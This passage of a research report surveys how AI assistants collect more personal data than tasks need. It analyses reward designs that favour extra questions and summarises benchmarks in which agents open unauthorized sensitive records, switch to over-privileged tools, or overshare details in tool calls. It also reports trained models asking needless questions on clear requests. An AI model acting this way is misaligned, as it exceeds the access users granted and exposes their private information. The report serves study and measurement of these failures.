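Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of checklist to train a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table uses invented questions to show how their reward for any message before the final turn applies to those four items.

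| Assistant's message | Checklist items it asks about | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a diagnosis | None | −2.0 |
| "Who is the patient's employer?" | 0 of 4 | −0.8 |
| "How old is the patient?" | 1 of 4 | 0.8 |
| "How old is the patient, and who is their employer?" | 1 of 4 | 0.8 |
| Asks for all four items | 4 of 4 | 1.0 |
| Asks for all four items and the employer | 4 of 4 | 1.0 |

On the final turn, a correct answer earns 1.0, a wrong one loses 1.0, and asking yet another question loses 2.0.

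The reward therefore discourages messages that contain only surplus questions, and it prevents endless questioning. But it doesn't penalize a surplus question that shares a message with a useful one, and neither did Zhang and colleagues' scoring. The checklist also gives every item the same value, so a question about a psychiatric diagnosis can add as much to the reward as one about the patient's age.

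This reward encourages long lists of questions. The assistant can't see the checklist, so it has to guess what is on it. Adding a question to a message that already covers one item may raise the reward from 0.8 to 1.0 and can't lower it, so the safest strategy is to ask for everything that might matter.

The penalty for answering early applies even to an assistant that already has all the information. Unless the final turn moves earlier once the checklist is complete, that assistant loses 2.0 for answering and only 0.8 for asking a pointless question.

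### More correct answers, and more questions on clear requests

Zhao and colleagues trained one copy of the Qwen model on questions with missing details. They trained another on questions in which the user confidently asserts something false, with a similar reward for correcting the mistakes. Both did much better than the original at answering the incomplete questions:

| Model | Correct answers | Obtained every checklist item first | Answered clear requests directly |
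|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before this training | 33.2% | 21.4% | 100% |
| Qwen trained on missing details | 61.5% | 67.9% | 62.5% |
| Qwen trained on false claims | 61.7% | 80.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 100% |

The last column comes from IN3, a separate set of tasks that its creators labelled clear or vague. Before training, the Qwen model answered every clear task without asking a question. Afterwards, it asked one on three-eighths or half of them. This compares the same model before and after training, so it is good evidence that the training caused the change. But the published rates for clear tasks are all multiples of one-eighth, so there may have been only eight such tasks.

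The trained models may have learned that requests always lack details, because every question in the missing-details training lacked them. Zhao and colleagues describe the change as a conservative habit of asking first, which developers could adjust depending on how much they want to spare users extra questions. They treat it as a matter of efficiency and don't discuss privacy.

They also measured redundant questions, meaning those the assistant asks after it has obtained every item on the checklist. The share of conversations with at least one rose from 0.3% to 3.0% for the model trained on missing details. It reached 14.1% for the model trained on false claims, and 46.3% for that model on the kind of question it was trained on. These figures leave out surplus questions asked earlier, including any the assistant added to a useful message, so they can't show whether the reward produced the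 long lists it seems to encourage.

The checklists probably include more than the tasks need. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 56.7% of the answers right although it obtained every item in only 12.4% of conversations, so many items can't have been essential to a correct answer. Gemini is a stronger model than the small Qwen and some questions were multiple choice, both of which make it easier to do well with incomplete information. But an audit of 50 checklists also supports this conclusion, because it found that some removed details weren't strictly decisive and some items were worded too broadly.

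One medical checklist for a child who seems malnourished includes the child's exact age, the precise length of the mother's pregnancy, a detailed dietary history and the child's geographic origin. The diet probably matters a great deal. The origin might give a doctor a hint, but it would add little once the doctor knew the diet. The assistant earns reward for asking about both.

For comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen model an earlier prompt called First Ask Then Answer. It tells the model to seek missing information like an expert, but not to request phone numbers, ID numbers or "other sensitive data", whereas the reward used in training doesn't factor in sensitivity at all. The prompt raised accuracy from 33.2% to 49.1%, more than half of the gain from training. This doesn't show that the model obeyed the restriction, and medical questions are hard to answer without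 sensitive data.

### Rewarding the recovery of withheld facts

AskBench's simulated users leave things out, but they answer readily when asked. *RPS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies users who hold information back on purpose. Its method, Reinforcement Prompt Selection, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small separate program to choose which of several prepared instructions to give the model before each question.

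The aim is to recover as much as possible of what the user knows, including facts that the user would rather conceal. If $d_t$ is the distance between what the assistant knows after round $t$ and the user's full set of facts, the reward is

$$r_t=\frac{d_{t-1}-d_t}{d_{t-1}}.$$

The reward is the share of the remaining gap that the latest answer closed. Cutting the distance from 0.8 to 0.6 gives a reward of 0.25, while cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 gives 0.5, although the second step is half as large. Wang and colleagues chose this form so that the reward wouldn't shrink as the assistant learned more. As a result, the last withheld fact can bring as much reward as everything the user said freely. A curiosity bonus based on changes in probability would be small by then.

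Reinforcement Prompt Selection was tested on simulated consultations between a lawyer and a criminal defendant, based on 1,000 Chinese court cases and a more detailed version of the same cases. A language model played the defendant and tended to conceal unfavourable facts unless the lawyer asked about them directly. After ten rounds, Reinforcement Prompt Selection had the highest score on both versions. A model with no special instructions scored lower than a model given any of the four fixed sets of instructions.

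The score is a poor measure of how much the users revealed. It takes each fact the assistant extracted, finds the most similar fact in the case record, and averages those similarities. An assistant that extracted one fact exactly and missed the rest would get a perfect score. The score also doesn't separate concealed facts from those the defendant volunteered. The method may well have uncovered more of what the defendants were hiding, but the published results can't show how much.

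Persistent questioning is reasonable in this application, because a defence lawyer often needs to know the worst facts to prepare for them. But the target was the entire record, including facts labelled "legally insignificant or irrelevant" in the simulation. Rewarding a model for recovering those facts rewards over-collection, even where close questioning is normal.

Wang and colleagues advise anyone who deploys such a system to keep human experts in charge, be transparent with users and get their informed consent. The reward includes none of these conditions, so the deployer would have to impose them.

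### HealthBench credits questions about health

Evaluations can also create an incentive to ask questions, because developers want their models to score well and can train on similar criteria. OpenAI's HealthBench, a prominent example, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each ending with a user message for the model to answer. According to TechRound, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries, and physicians wrote a checklist of criteria for each conversation. A criterion can add up to ten points or carry a penalty. Another model decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum possible, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

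*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes context-seeking, one of the benchmark's seven themes, as a test of whether a model notices that important clinical details are missing and asks for them. Because only important details count, a physician has to decide what to credit in each case. This is much better than a general bonus for asking questions.

Penalties for bad answers add to the incentive to learn about the user. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to score the AI summaries in Google's search results on 495 context-seeking questions. For 335 of these questions, the checklist included at least one penalty for inaccurate or harmful content. A model may avoid such a penalty by asking for a missing detail instead of guessing.

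An unneeded question, by contrast, does not lower a reply's score unless a physician wrote a criterion that penalizes it. Suppose a reply meets criteria worth 14 of 20 possible points, for a score of 70%. If it also asks what the patient does for a living, and no criterion mentions that, the score is still 70%. The same question might earn points in a case of lung disease, where exposure to dust at work can matter.

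Asking more questions doesn't always raise the score either. Zhao and colleagues tested their models on 500 HealthBench conversations, scored by their own judge. Training with the missing-details reward raised one copy's score from 0.526 to 0.606, while training another copy to imitate sample conversations full of questions lowered its score to 0.247.

The more recent *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) builds on HealthBench's criteria and has assessors separate essential requests from useful but non-essential ones before they score a reply. This distinction would help to detect over-collection. A model that misses an essential item gets two out of five. A model that asks for everything essential still gets only three if its requests are badly targeted or poorly linked to the clinical uncertainty. The rubric's creators haven't yet tested this scale.

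### Why researchers want models to ask

Even strong models give many wrong answers when they lack context. On complete questions from AskBench's four sources, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 93% and GPT-4.1 about 82%. On the incomplete versions, they scored 57% and just under 50%. The two sets of questions don't match exactly, and Zhao and colleagues deliberately removed details that mattered. Both models are also well behind current ones, but even a more capable model can't know a patient's ECG reading unless someone supplies it.

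In medicine, such mistakes can be dangerous. A person whose chest pain began ten minutes ago may need an ambulance, while someone who has had the same mild ache for years probably doesn't. But users may not realise that they should mention when the pain started. *Towards Better Health Conversations* warns that standard tests may overestimate how well models help people, because they assume that users know which details to share. The attorneys who reviewed chatbots' legal advice similarly complained that the chatbots asked too little.

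The case for training a model to ask questions, rather than just telling it to, is that good questions are hard to choose. *Towards Better Health Conversations* cites earlier work in which models did worse after researchers prompted them to ask for clarification. A reward tied to specific missing facts can teach a model which questions help.

These are strong reasons to reward some questions, but not every disclosure, because the danger comes from missing a detail that would change the advice. Asking when a patient's chest pain started prevents a mistake, but asking about their marriage in the same message probably doesn't.

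### An unpriced question: a worked illustration

Even a reward that counts only the quality of the answer can encourage a model to ask for sensitive information too readily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant can answer now with an expected quality of 0.70, or ask one question and raise the expected quality to 0.78. Answering the question costs the user 0.03 in effort. The net gain is

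$$0.78-0.70-0.03=0.05.$$

Because the gain is positive, training favours asking the question. The calculation is the same whether the question is about the user's shoe size or their HIV status. If revealing the answer is a loss of 0.10 to a particular user, the exchange leaves that user worse off by 0.05, but the model still gets the higher reward. To change that, the reward would have to include a penalty for the user's loss of privacy.

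Penalizing a model for the effort it asks of users is a poor substitute for penalizing it for the sensitivity of what they disclose, because sensitive facts often take little effort to share. Describing a week's meals takes a while, but confirming an HIV diagnosis takes only a word. If the model presupposes the diagnosis, the user can confirm it by saying nothing. A developer who penalized effort alone might therefore push the model away from harmless questions that need long answers and towards intrusive ones that need short answers.

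Each question also takes the user less effort when several are asked together. If the user is already writing a reply, the penalty for requesting one more detail might be only 0.005, so a question that improved the answer by 0.01 would be worth asking. Few people would call the answer clearly worse without such a small improvement, so the detail would fail the test for necessary information.

### When a reward for information pays for surplus

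The illustration can be extended to rewards that value information for its own sake. Let $\Delta Q$ be the expected improvement in the answer, $\Delta I$ the expected gain in knowledge about the user, $\lambda$ the weight that the developer puts on that knowledge, and $c$ the cost in effort. Training favours a question when

$$\Delta Q+\lambda\,\Delta I>c.$$

The reward encourages over-collection when this condition holds for an unnecessary detail. Suppose a question doesn't improve the answer but improves the assistant's estimate of the user's type by 0.4. If that knowledge has a weight of 0.1, the bonus is 0.04, which exceeds the same effort penalty of 0.03, so the question is worth asking.

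If the reward put no weight on knowledge, such a useless question would lose 0.03. Small improvements to the answer could still justify sensitive questions, as in the illustration, but the assistant would have no reason to learn things that didn't affect the answer. A curiosity bonus can also be fairly safe if the developer limits the types to those that change what the assistant should do. It becomes riskier as the types describe more of the whole person.

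A model's incentive to press for information also depends on whether it is rewarded for asking or for getting an answer. AskBench's reward for a question depends on what the assistant asks about, and *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* counts an adequate request as sufficient even if the patient can't supply the information. Under either rule, an assistant can accept a refusal without losing credit for the question. The curiosity bonus and Reinforcement Prompt Selection reward the assistant only when its knowledge improves, so it has a reason to try again if a user declines to answer.

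## Do more capable models take more than they need?

In the most direct test so far, agents built on more capable models took more unnecessary data. But much of that trend comes from the weakest models, and tests of newer models give conflicting results. These experiments measure the unnecessary data that agents get through tool calls (requests to a program such as a database or file reader), not the unnecessary questions they ask users.

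### A narrow path in every case

In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,182 test cases in 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and law. In each case an agent gets an ordinary task and eight tools for searching records, reading files and sending messages. The records are invented, and nobody tries to trick the agent. The agent can finish every task without accessing data it doesn't need.

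Before testing any model, PrivacyPeek listed the information each task required, including an item only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. This report defines necessary information more loosely, to include details that make a result clearly better. Some of what PrivacyPeek counts as surplus may therefore be useful, such as a second record that confirms the first.

| Kind of over-acquisition | Example | Cases |
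|---|---|---|
| Opening an unrelated file with an ordinary name | Reading a staff roster while checking a patient's blood sugar | 217 |
| Opening an unrelated file with a sensitive name | Reading a file of passwords while checking a patient's blood sugar | 158 |
| Opening the requested file in another format | Reading a spreadsheet with psychiatric details when the user named a summary document | 145 |
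| Going outside the relevant period | Loading a patient's full history of vital signs to report today's | 138 |
| Requesting surplus fields | Retrieving a whole patient record to report two lab results | 218 |
| Opening a source marked confidential | Reading a judge's notes while reviewing a case file | 163 |
| Gathering evidence for a sensitive inference | Retrieving purchases that suggest a pregnancy to report a loyalty balance | 143 |

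The agent's choice is simplest in the cases about surplus fields. To report two blood sugar results, it can request the two fields by name or request every field with an asterisk. Both requests use the same tool on the same record, but the asterisk also returns the patient's national identity number and home address.

The *content exposure rate* is the share of cases in which surplus data reached the agent:

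$$\text{CER}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[K_c\cap O_c\neq\emptyset\right].$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases, $K_c$ is the list of surplus items in case $c$, and $O_c$ is everything the tools returned to the agent. The bracket is 1 if $K_c$ and $O_c$ share at least one item and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes one surplus address therefore scores the same as one that takes an entire medical history.

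### Where the correlation comes from

| Model | Tasks completed | Content exposure rate | Exposure rate in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.48% | 6.77% | 7.61% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.32% | 10.58% | 13.29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.76% | 15.99% | 17.21% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.53% | 18.36% | 19.36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.61% | 29.44% | 30.50% |
| Qwen3-30B | 79.95% | 21.07% | 23.07% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.03% | 48.22% | 48.73% |
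| GPT-4.1 | 83.76% | 27.75% | 30.81% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.70% | 20.56% | 22.51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.46% | 51.95% | 53.91% |

All ten models took more data than the task needed, in between 6.77% of cases (Llama-3.2-3B) and 51.95% (Claude Sonnet 4). Models that ranked higher on task completion also tended to rank higher on exposure, with a rank correlation of 0.818 (p < 0.01), where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly and 0 that they were unrelated.

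The gap between models is about as wide in the last column, which covers only completed tasks. This suggests that failing before they reach any data isn't the main reason weak models take less. But the weak models may have completed mostly easy tasks, which offer fewer opportunities to take more than the task needs.

The correlation is weaker among the more capable models. The four models that completed the fewest tasks fall in exactly the same order on both measures, but among the other six, the same calculation gives a correlation of only 0.14. With only six models and such similar completion rates, we can't rule out a trend, but there is little evidence that the better of two competent models takes more. GPT-5.1, for example, completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 but took surplus data in fewer than half as many cases.

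The ten models also come from only four families, and models from one developer tend to share training methods. Within the Llama and Qwen families, larger models had higher exposure rates. GPT-5.1, however, completed more tasks than the older GPT-4.1 and took surplus data less often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also took surplus data slightly less often than its predecessor, but it completed fewer tasks. Larger models may therefore take surplus data more often and newer models less often, although the test has only two pairs of successive models. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

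Users would seldom have noticed the surplus data. For every model, when surplus data reached the agent, at least 64% of its answers revealed none of the sensitive information the researchers were looking for. The researchers then disconnected the tools and asked a pointed question about that information, and the agents disclosed it in 17% to 58% of all cases. Some of these disclosures came from agents that, as far as the test could detect, had taken no surplus data, so those disclosures may have been inferences or lucky guesses.

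The researchers also instructed five of the models to protect listed kinds of personal data. Exposure fell from 48.22% to 36.47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 20.56% to 11.77% for GPT-5.1. It stayed above half its original rate for all five models.

### Newer models give conflicting results

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, found almost the opposite pattern in a related test, ToolPrivBench. They gave eleven models 544 tasks, each with six tools that could do the job. Three were ordinary, and three carried more authority or bypassed safeguards. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent might use a calendar reader or a tool that also opens emails and files. The ordinary tools could return temporary errors, and the researchers counted how often an agent turned to a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

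In the 99 tasks where the risk was taking more data than the task needed, the small Qwen3-8B did so 54.5% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 49.5%. GPT-5.2 did so 10.1% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 1.0%.

These low rates look less reassuring when compared with the number of tasks the agents finished. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 tasks on eight models in October 2026. In their version, each ordinary tool failed the first time the agent used it and worked the second time.

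| Model | Tasks completed | Used a powerful tool too early | Used a powerful tool at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.9% | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 66.7% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.8% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.0% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.4% | 63.4% | 87.7% |

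Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. That protects the user's data but leaves the task undone. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between completing tasks and using a powerful tool too early is about 0.67, similar to PrivacyPeek's result. But completion is a poor measure of capability here, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a much stronger model than Qwen3-30B. Completion also reflects how persistently an agent tries to finish.

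The same could be partly true of PrivacyPeek, where the correlation might mean that persistent agents take more. But PrivacyPeek's tools weren't designed to fail, so its completion rates probably track ability more closely.

The last column also gives a reason to doubt that newer, larger models are more restrained. Kimi K2.5 seldom used a powerful tool too early, but it eventually used one in 87.3% of tasks, even though retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. The Claude and GPT models may be restrained more because of how their developers trained them than because of their capability. Results can also depend heavily on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B's overall rate of premature use was 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the rerun.

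Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes opens sensitive records without the user's authorization. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents fill in web forms using a short summary from the user. The agents could also open more sensitive records, which the user hadn't authorized them to use. On a product return form, Claude Haiku 4.5 opened 2% of the sensitive sources and GPT-5.4 Mini opened 22% when the summary contained everything the form required. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 opened at least 74% and 90%, respectively, whether or not the summary was complete.

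This supports the idea that more capable models take more, but the evidence comes from one form, with ten attempts per model in each condition. The forms' wording also encouraged extra detail, so the larger models may just have responded to it more.

The software around a model can also affect how often an agent sends surplus data, even when the model's capability is the same. In *AgentRaft*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran five agent products on the same model with the same tools, using prompts that required an agent to read private data and send part of it to someone else. Among runs that followed the intended steps, Claude Code sent surplus data in 11.67% and Codex in 33.60%, almost three times as often.

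### What agents pass on to their tools

An agent can also reveal too much in its tool calls. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gave three older models 20 everyday requests, such as emailing a manager to ask for a day off. The requests contained personal details, and the study checked whether each tool call included sensitive details that the tool didn't need.

| Model | Calls with surplus details, standard instructions | Calls with surplus details, privacy instruction |
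|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0% | 76.2% |

In the email to the manager, all three models mentioned the user's severe anxiety and panic attacks. The user had already supplied these details, so the models collected nothing new. They shared unneeded information with the manager or with whoever operates the tool. Li and Xu chose requests full of personal information, so such oversharing is probably less common in ordinary use. Under standard instructions, the three models behaved too similarly to suggest any trend with capability.

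Li and Xu's remedy is a program that rewrites each tool call before it leaves the agent. It looks for sensitive details and compares them with the tool's specification to judge which ones the tool needs. It can then delete a detail, replace it with a more general one, substitute a placeholder or shorten it, for example by rounding map coordinates. The program also gives each call a privacy cost,

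$$PC=\sum_j S_j\,E\,N_j,$$

where $S_j$ is the sensitivity of detail $j$ on a scale from 1 to 4. $E$ represents the risk of exposure through the tool's operator, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement. $N_j$ is 1 if the tool doesn't need the detail and 0 if it does.

Suppose an agent sends a cancer hospital's name and full address to an outside weather service. The name scores 4 because it suggests a diagnosis, and the street and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. If the program changes the location to "New York, NY", the weather service still works and the total falls to zero.

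Across 307 tool calls, rewriting cut total measured disclosure by 81% to 92%, depending on the model. These figures cover only the details that the program detected, and its standard version found fewer than half of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers. In a separate test of 20 tasks, four map requests failed because the program had removed addresses they needed. Rewriting also does not limit the information the agent itself takes in.

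### Ask, look it up or open a private account

Agents can often either ask the user for information or look it up themselves. In *PrivacySkills*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) studied this choice by writing 55 tasks that each lacked one personal detail. The agent could ask the user for the detail, find it in a public source or open a private account. In one task, an agent booking a ride from an airport needs to know the arrival terminal. It can get this from the user, a public flight-tracking page or the user's travel account, but the account also contains passport details.

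Five open-weight models opened the private account in 30% of runs on average, ranging from 10% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 45% for Google's Gemma 4. When the user was unavailable, the average rose to 45%, even though the public source still had the answer. Telling the agent that the request was urgent made no difference.

The researchers then tried two kinds of privacy guidance. One was an instruction to prefer the least intrusive source that would suffice. The other was a label beside each option giving its intrusiveness, which was "minimal" for asking the user, "low" for the public source and "extreme" for the private account.

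| Guidance | Runs that opened the private account |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| Instruction | 28.9% |
| Labels | 22.7% |
| Instruction and labels | 14.9% |

The instruction did little by itself but roughly doubled the effect of the labels. When the researchers swapped the labels on the user and the private account, the agents opened the account in 33.8% of runs, even with the instruction. The effect of the labels therefore went beyond reminding the agents about privacy, and mislabelling a source could lead agents to open private accounts more often.

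Parkinson and colleagues got a similar result by stating how much authority each tool had. This information alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools until the ordinary ones had failed. With both the information and an instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Adding irrelevant information, such as each tool's response time, did not reduce premature use of powerful tools for any model.

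### Why a stronger model might take more

Need is unlikely to explain why stronger models take more data, because they can often work with less. Broad requests may just be easier to make. An agent can request every field by typing an asterisk, but to request only some fields it may first have to look up their names. PrivacyPeek gave its agents only six steps per task, so skipping that lookup could be worthwhile. But skipping it should help weaker models too, and none of these experiments varied only the effort a narrow request takes.

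The usual way of scoring agents could also encourage them to take more data than they need. An agent that lacks a fact may fail the task, but it loses no points for taking surplus data. Several experiments show that agents use more powerful tools or open more sensitive data when something keeps them from finishing a task. When Parkinson and colleagues made the ordinary tools work the first time, the share of tasks in which Qwen3-30B used a powerful tool too early fell from 63.4% to 6.1%. On Cheong and colleagues' medical form, GPT-5.4 opened 58.3% of the sensitive sources when the summary lacked a required detail and 16.7% when it was complete.

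Missing information doesn't always have this effect. On a job application, three models invented an email address instead of searching for the real one. On a travel booking, several models opened more sensitive sources when the summary was complete than when it was incomplete. These comparisons also varied the agents' circumstances, not their training, so they show that agents often act as if leaving a task unfinished were worse than taking extra data, but not how they came to act that way.

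Stronger models may also explore more by making more tool calls. Suppose each call has a 10% chance of returning surplus data. An agent that makes three calls has a 27% chance of receiving some, and an agent that makes six has a 47% chance, even if both are equally careful with each call. This could produce a trend like PrivacyPeek's, but the published results give exposure per case rather than per tool call, so they can't confirm this explanation.

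Labels alone reduced the agents' use of private accounts by only about a quarter. If the agents' only problem were not realising which sources are sensitive, accurate labels should have nearly solved it, so the agents also seem to give privacy too little weight.

The experiments show that obstacles cause over-acquisition and that poor information about sensitivity contributes to it. They don't explain why more capable models would over-acquire more. Parkinson and colleagues ran the version without failures on only their three small models, so we can't tell whether obstacles increase over-acquisition more in stronger models than in weaker ones.

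### Would the same models ask too many questions?

Findings about tool calls may not carry over to questions, because users can see a question and refuse to answer it. Questions also take up users' time, whereas unnecessary tool calls are easy to miss. Training on people's approval can therefore discourage questions without discouraging unnecessary tool calls. It discouraged questions when Meta trained a model to earn hearts from users. A more capable model might learn to ask users fewer questions while retrieving more data through tool calls.

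PrivacySkills shows that asking the user can replace opening private accounts. The model that opened private accounts least often, gpt-oss-120b, relied entirely on asking the user in 58% of runs. When the user was unavailable, its use of private accounts rose from 10% to 42%, close to the other models' rates. A researcher who counted only private accounts would have called it the most restrained of the five models, though it might have seemed the most intrusive if they had counted only questions.

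A focused question usually collects less information than a search of an account, because the user can supply one fact while the search may return a whole record. But an open question invites the user to share everything. Biéchy and colleagues rated asking as the least intrusive option even when the agent asked for a photo or a voice recording, which could reveal more than a public web page.

Being able to refuse a question protects users only if they recognise that the question is unnecessary. People in Zhan and colleagues' trial seldom refused questions from chatbots that also offered help. The largest model obtained the most information, though it had instructions to collect information.

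The agents in PrivacySkills needed the detail they asked for, so that test can't detect unnecessary questions. A researcher could give agents everything they need from the start, as with Cheong and colleagues' complete summaries, and then count the questions each model still asks and the private records it still opens.

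## How can over-collection be measured?

Researchers can measure over-collection by listing the facts each task needs, giving the tasks to an assistant, and counting the other personal details it obtains. The hard part is writing the list. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this the "semantic boundary problem" of working out what data a task needs when the user has stated it in everyday language.

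One recent study removed details from people's prompts until the answers got worse. Another recent study used models to classify each fact by whether the task required it. Neither study examined the questions assistants ask, but researchers could apply both methods to those questions.

### Removing details until the answer suffers

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, looked for the least a user could reveal and still get a useful answer. A language model first finds the personal details in a prompt. The search can then keep each detail, generalize it ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or replace it with a placeholder. It tries to solve

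$$\max_{a}\ \text{Priv}(\tau(x;a))\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{Util}\geq\gamma,$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $a$ is the choice made for each detail, and $\tau(x;a)$ is the rewritten prompt. Priv measures how well the new prompt protects privacy, Util measures how useful the answer is, and $\gamma$ is the lowest acceptable usefulness. Setting $\gamma$ amounts to deciding how much worse an answer must be to count as clearly worse.

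Suppose a user writes, "I'm Dana, a nurse in Toledo, and I mailed my tax return two weeks ago. Is my refund late?" The search would proceed as follows:

1. It tests each detail separately, leaving the others in place. Without "two weeks ago", the assistant can't say whether the refund is late, and "recently" is no better. The search therefore locks that detail in.
2. It removes the name, job and city together and checks the new answer. If the answer is still useful, the search stops.
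3. If the answer fails, the search makes several new versions, each of which restores one detail by one step. For example, the placeholder for Toledo might become "a city in Ohio".
4. It tries these versions in order of rising disclosure and keeps the first that passes. If none passes, it keeps the original prompt.

Five details allow 243 versions of a prompt, so settling some details at the start saves a lot of work. The search ranks the versions using a small model that judges which of two prompts reveals less. This model agreed with human raters 71% of the time, and 89% of the time when at least four-fifths of the raters agreed with each other.

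### Stronger models can work from less

Zhou and colleagues tested nine models on 533 prompts. Of these, 315 were real chatbot requests from two public collections, ShareGPT and WildChat. The other 218 were multiple-choice questions about medicine (MedQA) and law (CaseHOLD). For the real requests, GPT-4o judged whether the new answer still covered the user's needs. For the multiple-choice questions, the model had to choose the right option five times in a row.

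| Model | Details removed, real requests | Generalized | Kept | Details removed, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 79.6% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 91.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.5% | 10.6% | 11.9% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 75.3% | 12.5% | 12.2% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
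| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

On real requests, the larger Qwen model needed far fewer of the details than the smaller one, and the more capable of the three OpenAI models also needed fewer. The trend is weaker across developers, and the tiny Qwen model accounts for much of the range. Newer models have replaced all nine, but the result is evidence that need doesn't explain why the more capable agents in PrivacyPeek collected more information.

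Whether a detail is necessary depends partly on the model. A question could improve a weak model's answer but not a strong one's. To compare models fairly, researchers should probably judge them all against the same list of details that the user's purpose requires, and report separately which details each model could have done without.

The search measures what the model needs to receive, which can be less than the finished result contains. Before GPT-4o judged an answer to a real request, a program replaced the placeholders with the original details. A letter needs its sender's name, for example, but the model can write the letter without knowing the name if the user's device adds it later. The high percentages therefore don't mean that 80% or 90% of what people tell chatbots is useless.

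### Why a model can't simply judge what was needed

Asking a model directly which details a task needs would take much less computation than the search. Zhou and colleagues tried this too, telling models to choose the most private treatment that would preserve the quality of the answer. The models usually revealed more than GPT-5 needed according to the search, and they tended to generalize details they could have removed.

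The error was large for GPT-4.1 on the legal questions. The search found that GPT-4.1 could answer correctly with 401 of 402 details removed, but when it made the choice itself, it removed none, generalized 380 and kept 22. GPT-5 did much better, removing 348. A judge that made the same errors as GPT-4.1 would probably accept many of an assistant's unnecessary questions as necessary.

The search can also underestimate how much information a task needs. On the medical questions, it removed 647 of 743 health details, and GPT-4.1 nano still answered correctly every time. A doctor would struggle to diagnose a patient from what was left. The model may have used clues in the answer options or memorized the questions during training, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

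Checking many versions also gives the search many chances to stop too early. Suppose GPT-4o wrongly accepts 5% of inadequate answers. If the search tries ten inadequate versions before reaching an adequate one, it has about a 40% chance of stopping at one of them ($1-0.95^{10}$). Because the search starts with the most private versions, these errors make details look less necessary than they are.

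### Reading each fact against the task

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) labels facts without deleting them. Its benchmark tests whether an assistant that replies to messages for a user reveals information about the user's health, religion or finances. The assistant has about 30 statements about the user in memory and receives a routine request, such as a message about a conference hotel.

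Three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, produced the labels in two steps. They first read each of 300 memory statements separately and extracted any explicit constraint, meaning a stated restriction that would rule out some plans. Only 66 statements contained one. For each of these 66 statements, the models then judged whether a reply to each of ten requests had to address its constraints, 660 decisions in all. They agreed on 94.5% of these, and the researchers decided the remaining 36 by hand.

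In one case, a coordinator invites Paula to a four-day conference and asks whether the hotel should arrange anything special. Paula has a meeting on Friday from 11:30 to 12:30, and checkout is at noon. All three models agreed that the reply had to mention the conflict but didn't have to mention her vegetarian diet or the insulin she takes for type 1 diabetes.

GPT-6.1 Sol's reply asked for "a refrigerator suitable for storing insulin". Another model saw only this reply and guessed that Paula had diabetes. It never guessed this in control runs where the assistant's memory had no diabetes records, so Huang and colleagues counted the reply as a leak.

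These indirect clues were common. When instructed not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol never named a sensitive condition that the task didn't require, so a search for only explicit statements would have found nothing. But the recipient's first guess at the condition was still right in 21.0% of cases after the researchers subtracted the rate in the control runs. They counted a case if any of five replies gave the condition away.

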